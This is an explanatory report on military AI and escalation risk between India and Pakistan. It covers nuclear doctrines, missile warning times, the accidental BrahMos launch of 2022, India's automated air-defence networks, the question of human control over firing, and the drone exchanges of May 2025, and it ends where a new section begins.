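# Military AI and algorithmic targeting in India and Pakistan: nuclear escalation risks, human control and gaps in the rules

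## Two nuclear rivals and the terms needed to discuss their use of AI

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours. They have fought several wars since British rule ended in 1947, most of them over Kashmir, a region that both claim and each governs in part. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Their armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into intelligence analysis, target selection, drones and air defence. Neither government has signalled support for letting software decide on nuclear use. In *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), the analyst Sahar Khan argues that the danger lies in conventional forces, because AI speeds up the fighting and changes what each side thinks the other can find and destroy, and clashes between these two countries quickly lead to nuclear signalling. The strength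 of this argument depends on what the two states have said they would do with their nuclear weapons and how little time they would have to decide.

### Doctrines and arsenals

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, under a doctrine that the Prime Minister's Office (2003) set out. India will use them only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and that retaliation will be "massive". The one exception is that India keeps the option of a nuclear reply to a major biological or chemical attack. Only the civilian political leadership can authorise use, through a council that the prime minister chairs. The 2003 statement introduced both the exception and the threat of massive retaliation, which were not in a semi-official draft of 1999, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

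Pakistan has published no comparable document, so *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs its doctrine largely from the remarks of retired officials. The most prominent is Khalid Kidwai, a retired lieutenant general who advises the National Command Authority, the body under the prime minister that oversees the arsenal. In May 2024 Kidwai said that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". The posture is called "full spectrum deterrence", which Kidwai describes as having weapons of several sizes, with ranges from zero to 2,750 km, for use against cities, military forces or an army in the field.

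Nasr, a ballistic missile with a range of 70 km, is at the short end of that spectrum. Pakistani officials present it as the answer to Cold Start. Sankaran's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* describes Cold Start as a supposed Indian plan to seize narrow slices of Pakistani territory quickly after a terrorist attack and then trade them for the extradition of extremists. Kidwai has estimated that India would attack with eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, within two to four days. Nasr lets Pakistan threaten such a force with a nuclear strike on the battlefield. *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (Kazmi, 2026), a Pakistani brigadier's defence of the policy, denies that Pakistan ever called the missile tactical, on the ground that no nuclear weapon deserves that word. But Kristensen and colleagues quote Kidwai in 2015 on "the variety of tactical nuclear weapons in Pakistan's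 inventory", and Pakistan's foreign secretary used the term soon afterwards.

Under the two countries' doctrines, a single nuclear strike on the battlefield could escalate to attacks on cities. If Pakistan fired one nuclear-armed Nasr missile at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil, India's stated policy would call for massive retaliation, and Pakistan could respond by striking Indian cities. Pakistani planners may doubt that India would retaliate massively, and Indian planners may doubt that Pakistan would fire the Nasr, but neither side can test its doubt without risking nuclear war.

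Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the following estimates for January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The totals are approximate because they are based on observed forces and the amount of fissile material each state has probably produced.

| State | Warheads | Change during 2025 | Longest-range land-based missile in service | Peacetime state of the warheads |
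|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | about 190 | small increase | Agni-V, over 5,000 km | mostly in storage; perhaps 12 on one submarine |
| Pakistan | about 170 | none | Shaheen-II, 2,000 km | in storage, apart from the launchers |
| China | about 620 | up from about 600 | DF-5B, 13,000 km | mostly in storage; perhaps up to 34 deployed |

The newest dispute is over the dozen warheads on an Indian submarine. India long kept warheads and launchers apart, which makes a sudden or unauthorised launch difficult. Kristensen and Korda think that India may have begun to load a few warheads for occasional patrols, though they consider this very uncertain. In a speech in London in 2026, Mazhar Jamil, another adviser to Pakistan's command authority, cited the SIPRI assessment as a sign of "an offensive first-strike posture", as Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike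 posture* (2026) reported. Kidwai said that Pakistan might review its own deployments, according to Indian Defence News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026). Many analysts instead see the submarine as a means of retaliation, and the known facts fit both interpretations. A state that promises only to strike second needs weapons that will survive a surprise attack, and a submarine can survive one by hiding.

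### China as the third party

India also plans against China, with which it fought a border war in 1962. China has more than three times as many warheads as India, so an arsenal adequate against Pakistan alone could seem too small to New Delhi. India's modernisation programme increasingly focuses on weapons that can reach targets throughout China, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Agni-V missile can already reach China's east coast, according to South Asian Voices' *Launching an expanded missile flight test notification regime*.

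Pakistan has to reckon with the same weapons. *Strategic sanity*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, objects that India has announced no separate posture or command arrangement for its two rivals. The article treats the Chinese threat as largely a pretext. The ranges in the SIPRI chapter give this complaint some support in the case of submarine-launched missiles. Those now on India's submarine fly about 700 km, too short to reach China's main cities from the Indian Ocean, and a 3,500 km replacement is not due until about 2027. The complaint is much weaker for land-based missiles, since the Agni-V can fly far further than it would need to reach any target in Pakistan. AI is likely to raise similar suspicions. If India develops software to find Chinese missile launchers in satellite images, Pakistani planners will assume that it can search for theirs.

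### Minutes of warning

Each country's launch sites are a short distance from the other's capital, and no technology can change that. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated that a missile could fly from a likely launch site to a likely target in as little as 300 seconds. They found that ground radar and infrared satellites would give about the same warning, enough at best to confirm that the signal was genuine, with no time left for leaders to consult. A state that wanted to fire before the missiles landed, a policy known as launch on warning, would have to fix its response in advance and make it automatic, and a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. Sensors have improved since 2003, but they can only give a defender more of the 300 seconds to use.

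Lewis estimates in *Night of Murder* that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would take about seven minutes to reach New Delhi and an Indian Pralay under six to reach Islamabad. A Soviet intercontinental missile would have needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States.

Defenders would spend much of the short time available working out what was coming. Both states have missiles and aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a radar operator cannot tell which kind is on its way. Specialists call this mixing of conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. After the fighting of May 2025, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile might be nuclear, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The figure rests on one politician's word. Missiles with several warheads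 would make the task harder. A single launch of Pakistan's Ababeel, still in development, would send warheads along diverging paths during a flight of five to ten minutes, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, and Indian defenders would have to track them all.

Pakistan keeps its warheads off its launchers, and India mostly does the same, which offsets the short flight times. In peacetime, neither country could launch much of its arsenal within five minutes of an order. That delay would shrink in a crisis as crews fitted warheads and drove launchers out of their garrisons.

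### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for an impartial investigation. On 7 May India launched Operation Sindoor, striking what it called terrorist infrastructure at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. An air battle followed, and over the next two days both sides exchanged artillery fire, missiles and large numbers of drones. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases, and Kristensen and Korda assess that some of the Pakistani bases have nuclear missions. Both governments announced a ceasefire that day, after American diplomacy and a hotline call between the two armies' heads of operations. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the violence as the worst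 between the two countries since the 1999 Kargil war, while BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* describes it as the worst since the 1971 war.

Much else about those four days is in dispute. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early review of the evidence, describes "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation" that still obscure what happened. Pakistan claimed to have shot down three Rafales, a MiG-29 and an Su-30. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, published by the American research institute NBR, states as fact that Pakistan shot down four jets, including a Mirage that is not on Pakistan's list. India says that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 sites on 8 May, while Pakistan denied at the time that it had launched any. More than a year later, the two countries still had competing narratives of the crisis, which Pervaiz (2026) compares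 in *One Year After Pahalgam*. Claims about what AI did in the conflict come from the same officials and deserve the same caution.

### Stability and escalation

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither nuclear rival has a strong incentive to strike first or to build the arms to do so. Crisis stability is the part that concerns incentives to strike first during a confrontation. The main threat to it is counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Lewis explains that a counterforce attack works best before the other side has dispersed its launchers, so a state considering one has a reason to attack early, and a state that fears one has a reason to disperse, or even fire, earlier still. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang have found signs of what they call a "flirtation with preemptive counterforce" in Indian debate.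 Indian critics reply that the two cherry-picked their evidence, but Lewis finds Clary and Narang more persuasive. Khan argues in a commentary that fear of a counterforce attack can matter as much as the capability, because AI-assisted surveillance can weaken crisis stability just by changing a government's belief about whether its forces would survive.

The stability–instability paradox is that when two rivals are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small conventional one or to tolerate militants who attack the other. South Asian Voices (2025) sees this paradox in India's responses to terrorist attacks, which included a mobilisation in 2001, raids across the line of control in Kashmir in 2016, an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and a much wider set of strikes in 2025. BASIC (2026) argues that past crises ended partly because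 each side trusted the other not to force it into humiliating defeat or use nuclear weapons. These accounts can both be true, because the trust that helps end a crisis also encourages new ones.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and analysts divide it by what the people responsible intended.

Deliberate escalation, the simplest case, occurs when leaders knowingly raise the level of violence to gain something or to avoid losing. India's strikes of 7 May 2025 fit this description. India took nearly two weeks to authorise them, according to War on the Rocks.

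Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a threshold. India's strike on Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad, may be an example. The base is just over a mile from the military-run body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, and Clary told reporters that the attack may have looked more dangerous than India intended, as BusinessWorld reported. Pakistan's foreign minister said that the strike left "no option but to retaliate". Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, though the defence minister later said that none took place. The public record does not show whether anyone in Islamabad thought the strike was the start of an attack on Pakistan's nuclear forces.

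Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In March 2022 India fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake. An Indian inquiry, quoted by the Pakistani think tank CASS, blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure. The accident could have led to escalation, but Pakistan did not retaliate.

AI can blur these categories. Suppose software ranks an air base as a high-priority target, but its data doesn't identify the nuclear headquarters nearby. An officer who approves the strike acts deliberately, but the mistake comes from a gap in the data.

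### Decision support, autonomy and the human role

Ordinary automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. An air-defence computer might sound an alarm whenever a radar track passes a certain speed on a certain heading, and an engineer can explain the alarm by looking up the rule. Most recent military AI relies on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. Developers give the program thousands of labelled images, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, then applies those numbers to new images. Its errors are harder to foresee because nobody wrote the resulting rule and often nobody can read it. A program that learned to recognise missile launchers from clear daytime pictures may do badly with camouflage or decoys without showing any sign of it.

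A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and recommends or ranks options, leaving the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Either can use machine learning or rules written by programmers. A gun that fires at anything above a set speed is autonomous but not intelligent, while a very capable image-recognition program that only puts marks on an officer's map is decision support. India's targeting software in 2025 and the drones that both sides flew need to be classified one by one, because the word "AI" in an official statement does not show which kind of system it describes.

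Three phrases describe the human role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can approve or stop it. One weapon may offer all three as settings, so which phrase applies depends on how the crew is using it at the time. Diplomats have argued for years over which of these arrangements the law should allow.

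Public positions on nuclear weapons are fairly clear. India's doctrine reserves the decision to use them to a political council, and China and the United States affirmed in 2024 the importance of human control over nuclear use (SIPRI, 2026). AI already contributes to many systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda assume its main role there is support work such as maintenance and training, rather than targeting or launch.

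In conventional forces, a person in the loop may have less control than the phrase suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Khan expects it to be worst in a crisis, amid jamming, deception and partial information. An officer who must approve a strike within thirty seconds, and whose only evidence comes from the system that recommended it, is formally in the loop but cannot independently check whether the recommendation is wrong.

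## The accidental missile of 2022 and automated air defence

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, into Pakistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), this was almost certainly the first time that one nuclear-armed state had accidentally fired a missile at another, unless one counts a Soviet missile that strayed into China in 1986. No published account links AI to the accident. But Pakistani officers had to judge within minutes, from radar alone, whether an attack had begun, and both countries are building networks that automate part of that work.

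### The flight and the warning time

Pakistan's military published the times of the missile's flight to the second. Dawn (2022) reported that Pakistani radars picked up the missile near Sirsa, in the Indian state of Haryana, at an altitude of 40,000 feet and a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3 (2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound). The missile flew south-west for 70 to 80 km, turned north-west, crossed the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged some property but hurt nobody.

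| Event | Pakistan time | Time since first radar contact |
|---|---|---|
| First radar contact, 104 km inside India | 18:43:43 | 0:00 |
| Turn towards Pakistan (calculated from distance and speed) | about 18:45 | 1:20 to 1:50 |
| Border crossing | 18:46:45 | 3:02 |
| Crash near Mian Channu, after 124 km in Pakistan | 18:50:29 | 6:46 |

The published speed and Pakistan's timing don't quite match. At 40,000 feet sound travels at about 295 metres per second, so Mach 2.5 to 3 is roughly 740 to 885 metres per second, and a missile at that speed covers 124 km in 2 minutes 20 seconds to 2 minutes 48 seconds. Pakistan timed it at 3 minutes 44 seconds, an average of about Mach 1.9. The missile probably slowed as it ran out of fuel and came down, because the published speed does fit the Indian part of the flight. At that speed it would have covered 134 to 161 km in 182 seconds, enough for the first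 leg, the turn and the run to the border. A tracking error would also explain the extra time.

Indian officials dispute the track. They said the missile took off near Ambala, some 175 km from where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala but none near Sirsa. The missile would have needed three to four minutes to cover those 175 km. If India is right, Pakistan's radars missed about a third of the flight, although Pakistan's military told reporters that it had tracked the missile from its point of origin.

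For the first minute and a half after radar contact, Pakistani officials thought the missile was bound for a firing range in Rajasthan. It then turned towards Pakistan, which left a little over five minutes before impact, or would have left about four if the missile had kept its speed. That is close to the 300 seconds that Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana calculated for a ballistic missile. A target on the border would have had 75 to 100 seconds.

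A low approach would have cut the time much further, because the curve of the earth hides a low missile from a ground radar. The maximum line-of-sight distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the missile's and radar's heights in metres. For a missile at 15 metres and a radar on a 20-metre mast, that is 34 km, which a BrahMos would cover in 35 to 40 seconds. The 30 to 45 seconds that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister mentioned after the 2025 fighting is therefore at least physically plausible for a low-flying missile and a defender without airborne radar.

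### Two days without an explanation

Pakistani officials and unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) said that India did not use the hotline between the two armies. Bloomberg's sources said that Indian air force officers instead shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Parliament on 15 March that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan (Rediff, 2022). Analysts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took this as a possible sign that India had not tracked the missile.

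Pakistan's air force grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert, according to Indian press reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March. Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Neither government has confirmed this, though Pakistani officers' public statement that they had taken "whatever tactical actions had to be taken" is consistent with it.

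Local reports that night described a crashed trainer aircraft or drone. Pakistan's military had heard nothing from New Delhi when it briefed the press on 10 March. India's defence ministry admitted the launch on 11 March, expressing "deep regret" and blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Sharat Sabharwal, a former Indian ambassador to Pakistan, told The Wire (2022) that India could have informed Pakistan at once, but that "things take time to move in the system". On 12 March, in *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected an internal Indian inquiry as insufficient and demanded a joint one, which India did not grant.

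### What the inquiry found

India's explanation changed within a week. Singh's statement to Parliament no longer mentioned a technical malfunction, as The Wire noted, and officials began to blame human error. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that India had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, because it had signed a contract in January 2022 to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. Later court filings nevertheless support the claim of human error fairly well.

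The missile was on a mobile launcher with several others. Cables called combat connectors link each live missile to a junction box in the launcher's fire-control system. The convoy commander should have made sure that the crew unplugged them before the launcher left for an inspection. According to the air force's reply to the Delhi High Court, reported by The Economic Times, the connectors stayed plugged in, so a launch command could reach a live missile. The air force also said that the crew knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander. The missile appears to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could abort its flight after launch.

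The inquiry examined 16 witnesses and blamed three officers, whom the government dismissed in August 2022, according to The Tribune. It did not court-martial them. Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* (roughly $3 million) reports that the government said in an affidavit that a trial would have been "inexpedient" in so sensitive a case. Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the matter.

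One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged the dismissal in court. Sharma's petition alleged that two other officers had overridden pop-up safety warnings and a bright red notice about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force denied that the more senior of the two was responsible for the operation and called the allegations against that officer conjecture. In a later filing, covered in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), Sharma said that the written procedure did not make clear who had to unplug the connectors, and that a mission briefed with one missile had turned into a demonstration with three. If Sharma is right about the pop-ups, the software correctly warned of the danger and people dismissed the warning.

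Some Pakistani analysts do not accept that the launch was an accident. Atia Ali Kazmi argues that the court papers point to an "inadvertent or deliberate" launch, because carelessness is different from chance. The distinction is fair, but studies of escalation normally count carelessness as a kind of accident, and the filings reported so far describe carelessness but no plan to hit Pakistan.

The missile did not land near anything of military or political importance. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the crew had loaded a wartime route but no final target, a precaution like that of nuclear states that aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. Bloomberg's sources said instead that the missile had a destination but failed to reach it and therefore never armed. Pakistan called the missile unarmed, while the Indian Air Force called it a "combat missile" in a filing,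 so it may have carried a live warhead that did not arm. A year later, a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", as The Wire reported.

### How India's air-defence network works

Pakistan's officers did not shoot at the missile. They said that their peacetime rules differ from their wartime ones. It is unclear whether they could have hit it. India has since deployed a network intended to make such an interception quick, and has used it in combat.

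The network has two main parts. The air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS) gathers radar data nationwide. The army's Akashteer runs from vehicles and controls the guns and short-range missiles that protect troops against low-flying aircraft and drones. Both systems take in radar data, work out what is in the sky and pass targets to separate batteries and aircraft, which do the shooting. The army began to deploy Akashteer in April 2024 and has ordered 455 units. Reports from May 2025 disagree on how many the army had by then. Dinesh Kumar Pandey, a retired group captain, gives 107 in *IACCS* (2025), while Deccan Herald gives close to 200.

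The first step is detection, for which IACCS uses ground-based and airborne military radars, civilian air traffic control radars, and human observers, according to Pandey. Akashteer adds the army's own low-level radars.

The software then has to combine these reports. Two radars tracking one aircraft will place it at slightly different points, so the software must determine whether the reports describe one object or two. The usual method predicts where each known object should be at the next radar sweep, matches new detections to the nearest prediction, and combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. This produces a single map with one symbol for each object, which the air force calls the Recognised Air Situation Picture. Engineers have built such systems since the Cold War, and the method does not need machine learning.

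The air defence system then classifies the object as friendly, hostile or unknown. A friendly military aircraft answers a coded radio query, and an airliner has a transponder and a flight plan. An object that has none of these identifiers and flies at Mach 3 is a missile, and a simple rule is enough to label it. Small drones are harder to classify because their radar echoes can resemble those of birds, so a program trained on examples would help most with them.

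The IACCS software then automatically sends the data for each hostile track to the best-placed weapon, which may be a long-range S-400 missile squadron, an Akash missile battery, a fighter or an army gun, according to The Tribune's *IAF-Army defence network gets major upgrade for faster response*. This prevents two batteries from wasting missiles on the same target and lets a second layer fire if the first misses. The Tribune reports that the system reacts within seconds and that the upgrade, tested in a 2026 exercise, made it faster still.

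The sources are vague about the last step, the order to fire. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau promises "automated, real-time engagement decisions" in *Akashteer*. A trade magazine article, Defstrat's *India's Multi-layered Air Defence Network* (2025), refers to "automated weapons release permissions" without naming a source, but in the same sentence describes IACCS as "suggesting" interceptors, which would leave the choice to a person. Bharat Electronics, the maker, talks of helping front-line units make engagement decisions. The Akash missile has an "autonomous mode", but in air defence this commonly means that a battery cut off from higher control is using its own radar, with a crew still at the console.

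Some evidence suggests that people helped control the air defences. Pandey describes commanders at several levels reading the shared air picture. A photograph that the military released on 12 May 2025 shows staff at an IACCS centre doing so. On 10 May Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, an army spokesperson, said in Hindi that airliners flying from Lahore had forced India's air defences to act with great restraint, which implies that somebody was limiting what the batteries could shoot at. None of this establishes that a person approved each shot.

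| Step | How automatic it is | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Automatic, with some human observers | Not necessarily |
| Fusing radar tracks | Automatic | Defstrat says so; ordinary software can do it |
| Classifying | Largely automatic | Plausible for small drones; no details published |
| Choosing a weapon | Automatic, at least as a suggestion | Pandey says that AI helps; no details published |
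| Ordering fire | Not established | No evidence |

The government's long release on Akashteer uses the words "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" but never mentions AI. Pandey writes that AI helps IACCS to monitor enemy aircraft and make the best use of weapons, but gives no further detail. Nobody has published what any machine-learning component was trained on or how often it is wrong. On present evidence, the system is mainly a fast conventional network, perhaps with some machine learning in classification and weapon choice. Whether it is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the software gives the order to fire.

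### The claim of a perfect record

The Press Information Bureau said Akashteer "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May 2025. In The Week's *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (2025), a junior army officer also gave a figure of 100 per cent for drones, but supported it by saying that no drone had achieved its objective, which is a lower standard than shooting them all down.

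India's own military had already contradicted this. The Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) records Wing Commander Vyomika Singh saying on the morning of 10 May that the forces had stopped the "majority" of the threats and that equipment and personnel had suffered limited damage at the air force stations at Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj. Qureshi's Hindi version added a fifth station, Bathinda. The foreign secretary mentioned damaged property and injured civilians in two towns in Punjab. Four days later another government paper, the Press Information Bureau's *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), said only that infrastructure had remained "largely unaffected". The words "every inbound projectile" leave no room for the government to argue that the air force, not Akashteer, was responsible for defending the air stations, or that falling debris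 did the harm.

Pakistan claimed far more than limited damage, saying it had knocked out two S-400 systems at Adampur and destroyed the air base at Udhampur. India listed and rejected further Pakistani claims about airfields at Suratgarh and Sirsa, a BrahMos base at Nagrota and an ammunition depot at Chandigarh.

Independent evidence is much closer to India's account. Clary's review for the Stimson Center found that, after the air battle of 7 May, Pakistan inflicted "virtually no observable damage" on Indian military sites. It also found that India's defences largely defeated the drones and seemed to have worked against a limited number of ballistic missiles. The New York Times, quoted in National Herald's *India seems to have had 'clear edge' in targeting Pak military facilities*, found that available satellite images did not clearly show damage from Pakistani strikes, even at bases where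 other evidence pointed to some military action. The imagery analyst Damien Symon disputed Pakistan's claims about Adampur, according to India TV (2025).

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited Adampur on 13 May and posed in front of an intact S-400 launcher. This does not quite settle whether Pakistan hit the system. Clary saw no real evidence that it had, but in a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *Did Modi inadvertently confirm Pakistan's S-400 claim?*, he noted that Pakistan would be at least as likely to aim at the radar or command post as at a launcher.

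So the defences did well, but nobody can calculate what percentage of the attack they stopped. That would require a count of what Pakistan fired and of how many drones missed, lost their signal or carried no explosives. A lack of craters could result from a weak attack as well as a good defence. It also doesn't show how much Akashteer contributed, since jammers, guns and missile crews were all at work.

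### False alarms

A tally of interceptions also leaves out the error that matters most for escalation: treating something harmless as an attack. Indian air defence made this error during the fighting with Pakistan in February 2019, when it shot down one of India's own Mi-17 helicopters and killed six air force personnel. Akashteer's makers say that a shared air picture prevents such accidents. In principle it should, since a crew that can see every friendly aircraft is less likely to fire at one. India has published no figures on misidentifications, either for May 2025 or for normal days.

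The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on what is in the sky. Suppose, for illustration, that a network tracks 5,000 aircraft a day and wrongly labels one in 10,000 of them hostile. It would raise a false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. In a peaceful year, every alarm would be false. On a night when hundreds of drones cross the border, almost all the alarms would be real, even though the network's error rate was the same. A commander can reasonably let batteries fire quickly on such a night and require checks at other times, which is roughly how Pakistan's officers described their own rules in 2022.

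### The 2022 missile against an automated defender

Pakistan may already have part of such a network. Layton (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force, judges that on 7 May 2025 Pakistan had a high-quality picture of the air battle that combined data from airborne early-warning aircraft with other sources.

Saima Sial argues against automation in a blog post for the Pakistani think tank CISS. Sial writes that if AI had driven Pakistan's early-warning and air-defence systems in 2022, with the power to respond autonomously, the risk of misreading and retaliation "could have been catastrophic". Sial worries that such systems would bypass the people who chose to wait in 2022.

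Suppose the missile follows the same path against a Pakistani network that works like India's. Within seconds of radar contact near Sirsa, the software labels it a missile by its speed. Its projected path stays inside India for the first minute and a half. When it turns, the projected path swings across the border, and the network proposes a battery. If all this takes ten seconds, the duty officer still has nearly five minutes before the missile comes down. Automation leaves more time for checking at this stage, because officers who had to compare radar reports by telephone would have used up more of those minutes before they knew what they were looking at.

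It also gives the officer something to check against. The screen shows one missile, with no aircraft behind it and no second launch. In the real attack of 7 May 2025, Layton counts some 72 Indian fighters in four waves, and Pakistan had put 42 of its own into the air as they took off. A single missile in peacetime would be a poor way to start a war, and even less suited to destroying an arsenal. But the officer can rely on an empty screen only within radar range, and in 2022 Pakistan's radars apparently missed the first 175 km of the missile's flight. Radar also could not show why India had launched, and India, which alone knew the reason, said nothing for two days.

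The officer could also shoot the missile down. This would be much safer than a counter-strike, because destroying the missile over Pakistani soil would harm nobody in India and would give Pakistan's leaders less to avenge. But a battery with a range of 30 km has only about 34 seconds to hit a missile flying straight at it at Mach 3. A crew that must telephone for permission will be too late, so commanders have to delegate the decision in advance, either to the crew or to the software.

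Letting software decide whether to fire would have been dangerous that evening. India had issued no warning to pilots, and the missile passed close to airliners from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and India and crossed the routes of three more flights inside Pakistan. An interceptor that locked on to an airliner could have killed hundreds of people and left Pakistan to blame. Intercepting the missile might also have scattered the wreckage from which Pakistan could tell that no warhead had gone off. A long-range interceptor fired early enough to meet the missile at the border would have appeared on Indian radars as a Pakistani launch, perhaps before anyone in New Delhi knew about the stray missile.

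Sial does not distinguish between shooting down an incoming missile and retaliating against India. For the catastrophe to follow, Pakistan would have to connect the air-defence alarm to its strike missiles or adopt a policy of launching on warning, and it has announced neither. If Bloomberg's sources are right, though, officers prepared a strike in 2022 without any automation, and held back because of an assessment that something looked wrong. A faster alarm would remove that assessment only if commanders used the saved seconds to act sooner, or if officers came to trust the hostile label too much to question it.

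The timing of such an accident would matter more than the software. On 10 May 2025, with Indian missiles already hitting air bases, one stray BrahMos would have gone unnoticed among the rest. The worst time would have been the fortnight between the Pahalgam killings and India's first strikes, when Pakistan expected an attack and had begun evacuating likely targets. A single missile from Ambala would then have looked like the first of many, even if radar showed no others. Air-defence units expecting an attack are also likely to be on their wartime rules, with permission to fire already delegated. Neither country has published what conditions put its network on those rules or who can lift them.

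## Drones and loitering munitions in the May 2025 conflict

From the evening of 7 May to the evening of 9 May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other beyond Kashmir almost entirely with drones. Smugglers had flown drones over the border for years, but this was the first time both armed forces had sent them to do damage, according to Clary's review for the Stimson Center. Many were loitering munitions, armed drones that circle an area until they find or receive a target and then destroy themselves by hitting it. Only some models need a person to choose the target.

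### The exchange from 7 to 10 May

Drones played only a small part in India's opening strikes before dawn on 7 May. The Indian army reportedly used guided artillery and drone-delivered munitions against the seven targets in or near Kashmir, while missiles and glide bombs hit two sites deeper in Pakistan. India did not attack Pakistan's air defences that morning, as a sign of restraint, and it probably lost several aircraft. It then suspended crewed flights for two days, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*.

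India says Pakistan struck back that night with drones and missiles aimed at military targets in 15 places, from Srinagar in the north to Bhuj near the Arabian Sea. Pakistan denied it. On the morning of 8 May, India sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against air-defence radars at about 11 sites, probably with British-made Banshee target drones as decoys. India said it had neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore. Pakistan's military spokesman conceded that one drone had "partially succeeded" near the city and injured four soldiers, according to *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* in Dawn.

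The first Indian wave was also meant to locate Pakistani radars, according to The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025). A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, so a drone that tempts a crew to switch one on can expose a hidden site to attack by other weapons. Pakistani crews responded by setting up decoy radars and held back their missiles, using jammers and 35 mm guns instead. Ahmad (2026), in an article for a Pakistani think tank, adds that they waited for the drones to run down and then shot at them below 3,000 feet.

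By India's account, the largest Pakistani attack came the following night. In a briefing published by the Consulate General of India, Hong Kong (2025), an Indian military spokesperson said that Pakistan had tried to fly 300 to 400 drones into Indian airspace at 36 places between Leh, in the Himalayas, and Sir Creek, on the coast. The spokesperson said their "possible purpose" was to test air defences and gather intelligence. India again sent armed drones, against four air-defence sites, and said that one had destroyed a radar.

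Both sides added missiles on the night of 9–10 May. India used decoy drones and Harops alongside cruise missiles, and the wreckage of one drone injured a civilian near Nur Khan air base. Pakistan now attacked openly, launching Fatah missiles and larger drones at airfields, ammunition depots and army bases. Debris from the Yiha-III, a Turkish-designed attack drone, was widespread in India by dawn, though Clary had seen none on social media before 10 May.

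| Time | Indian drones | Pakistani drones |
|---|---|---|
| Before dawn, 7 May | Some of the strikes in and near Kashmir | None reported |
| Night of 7–8 May | None confirmed | India: drones and missiles at 15 places. Pakistan: no attack |
| Morning of 8 May | Pakistan: 30 Harops, 29 of them stopped. India: one system neutralised at Lahore | None reported |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan: 48 shot down by midday. India: one radar destroyed | India: 300–400 drones at 36 places. Pakistan: no attack |
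| Night of 9–10 May | Drones alongside missiles; no agreed count | Both sides confirm an attack; no agreed count |

### How far to trust the counts

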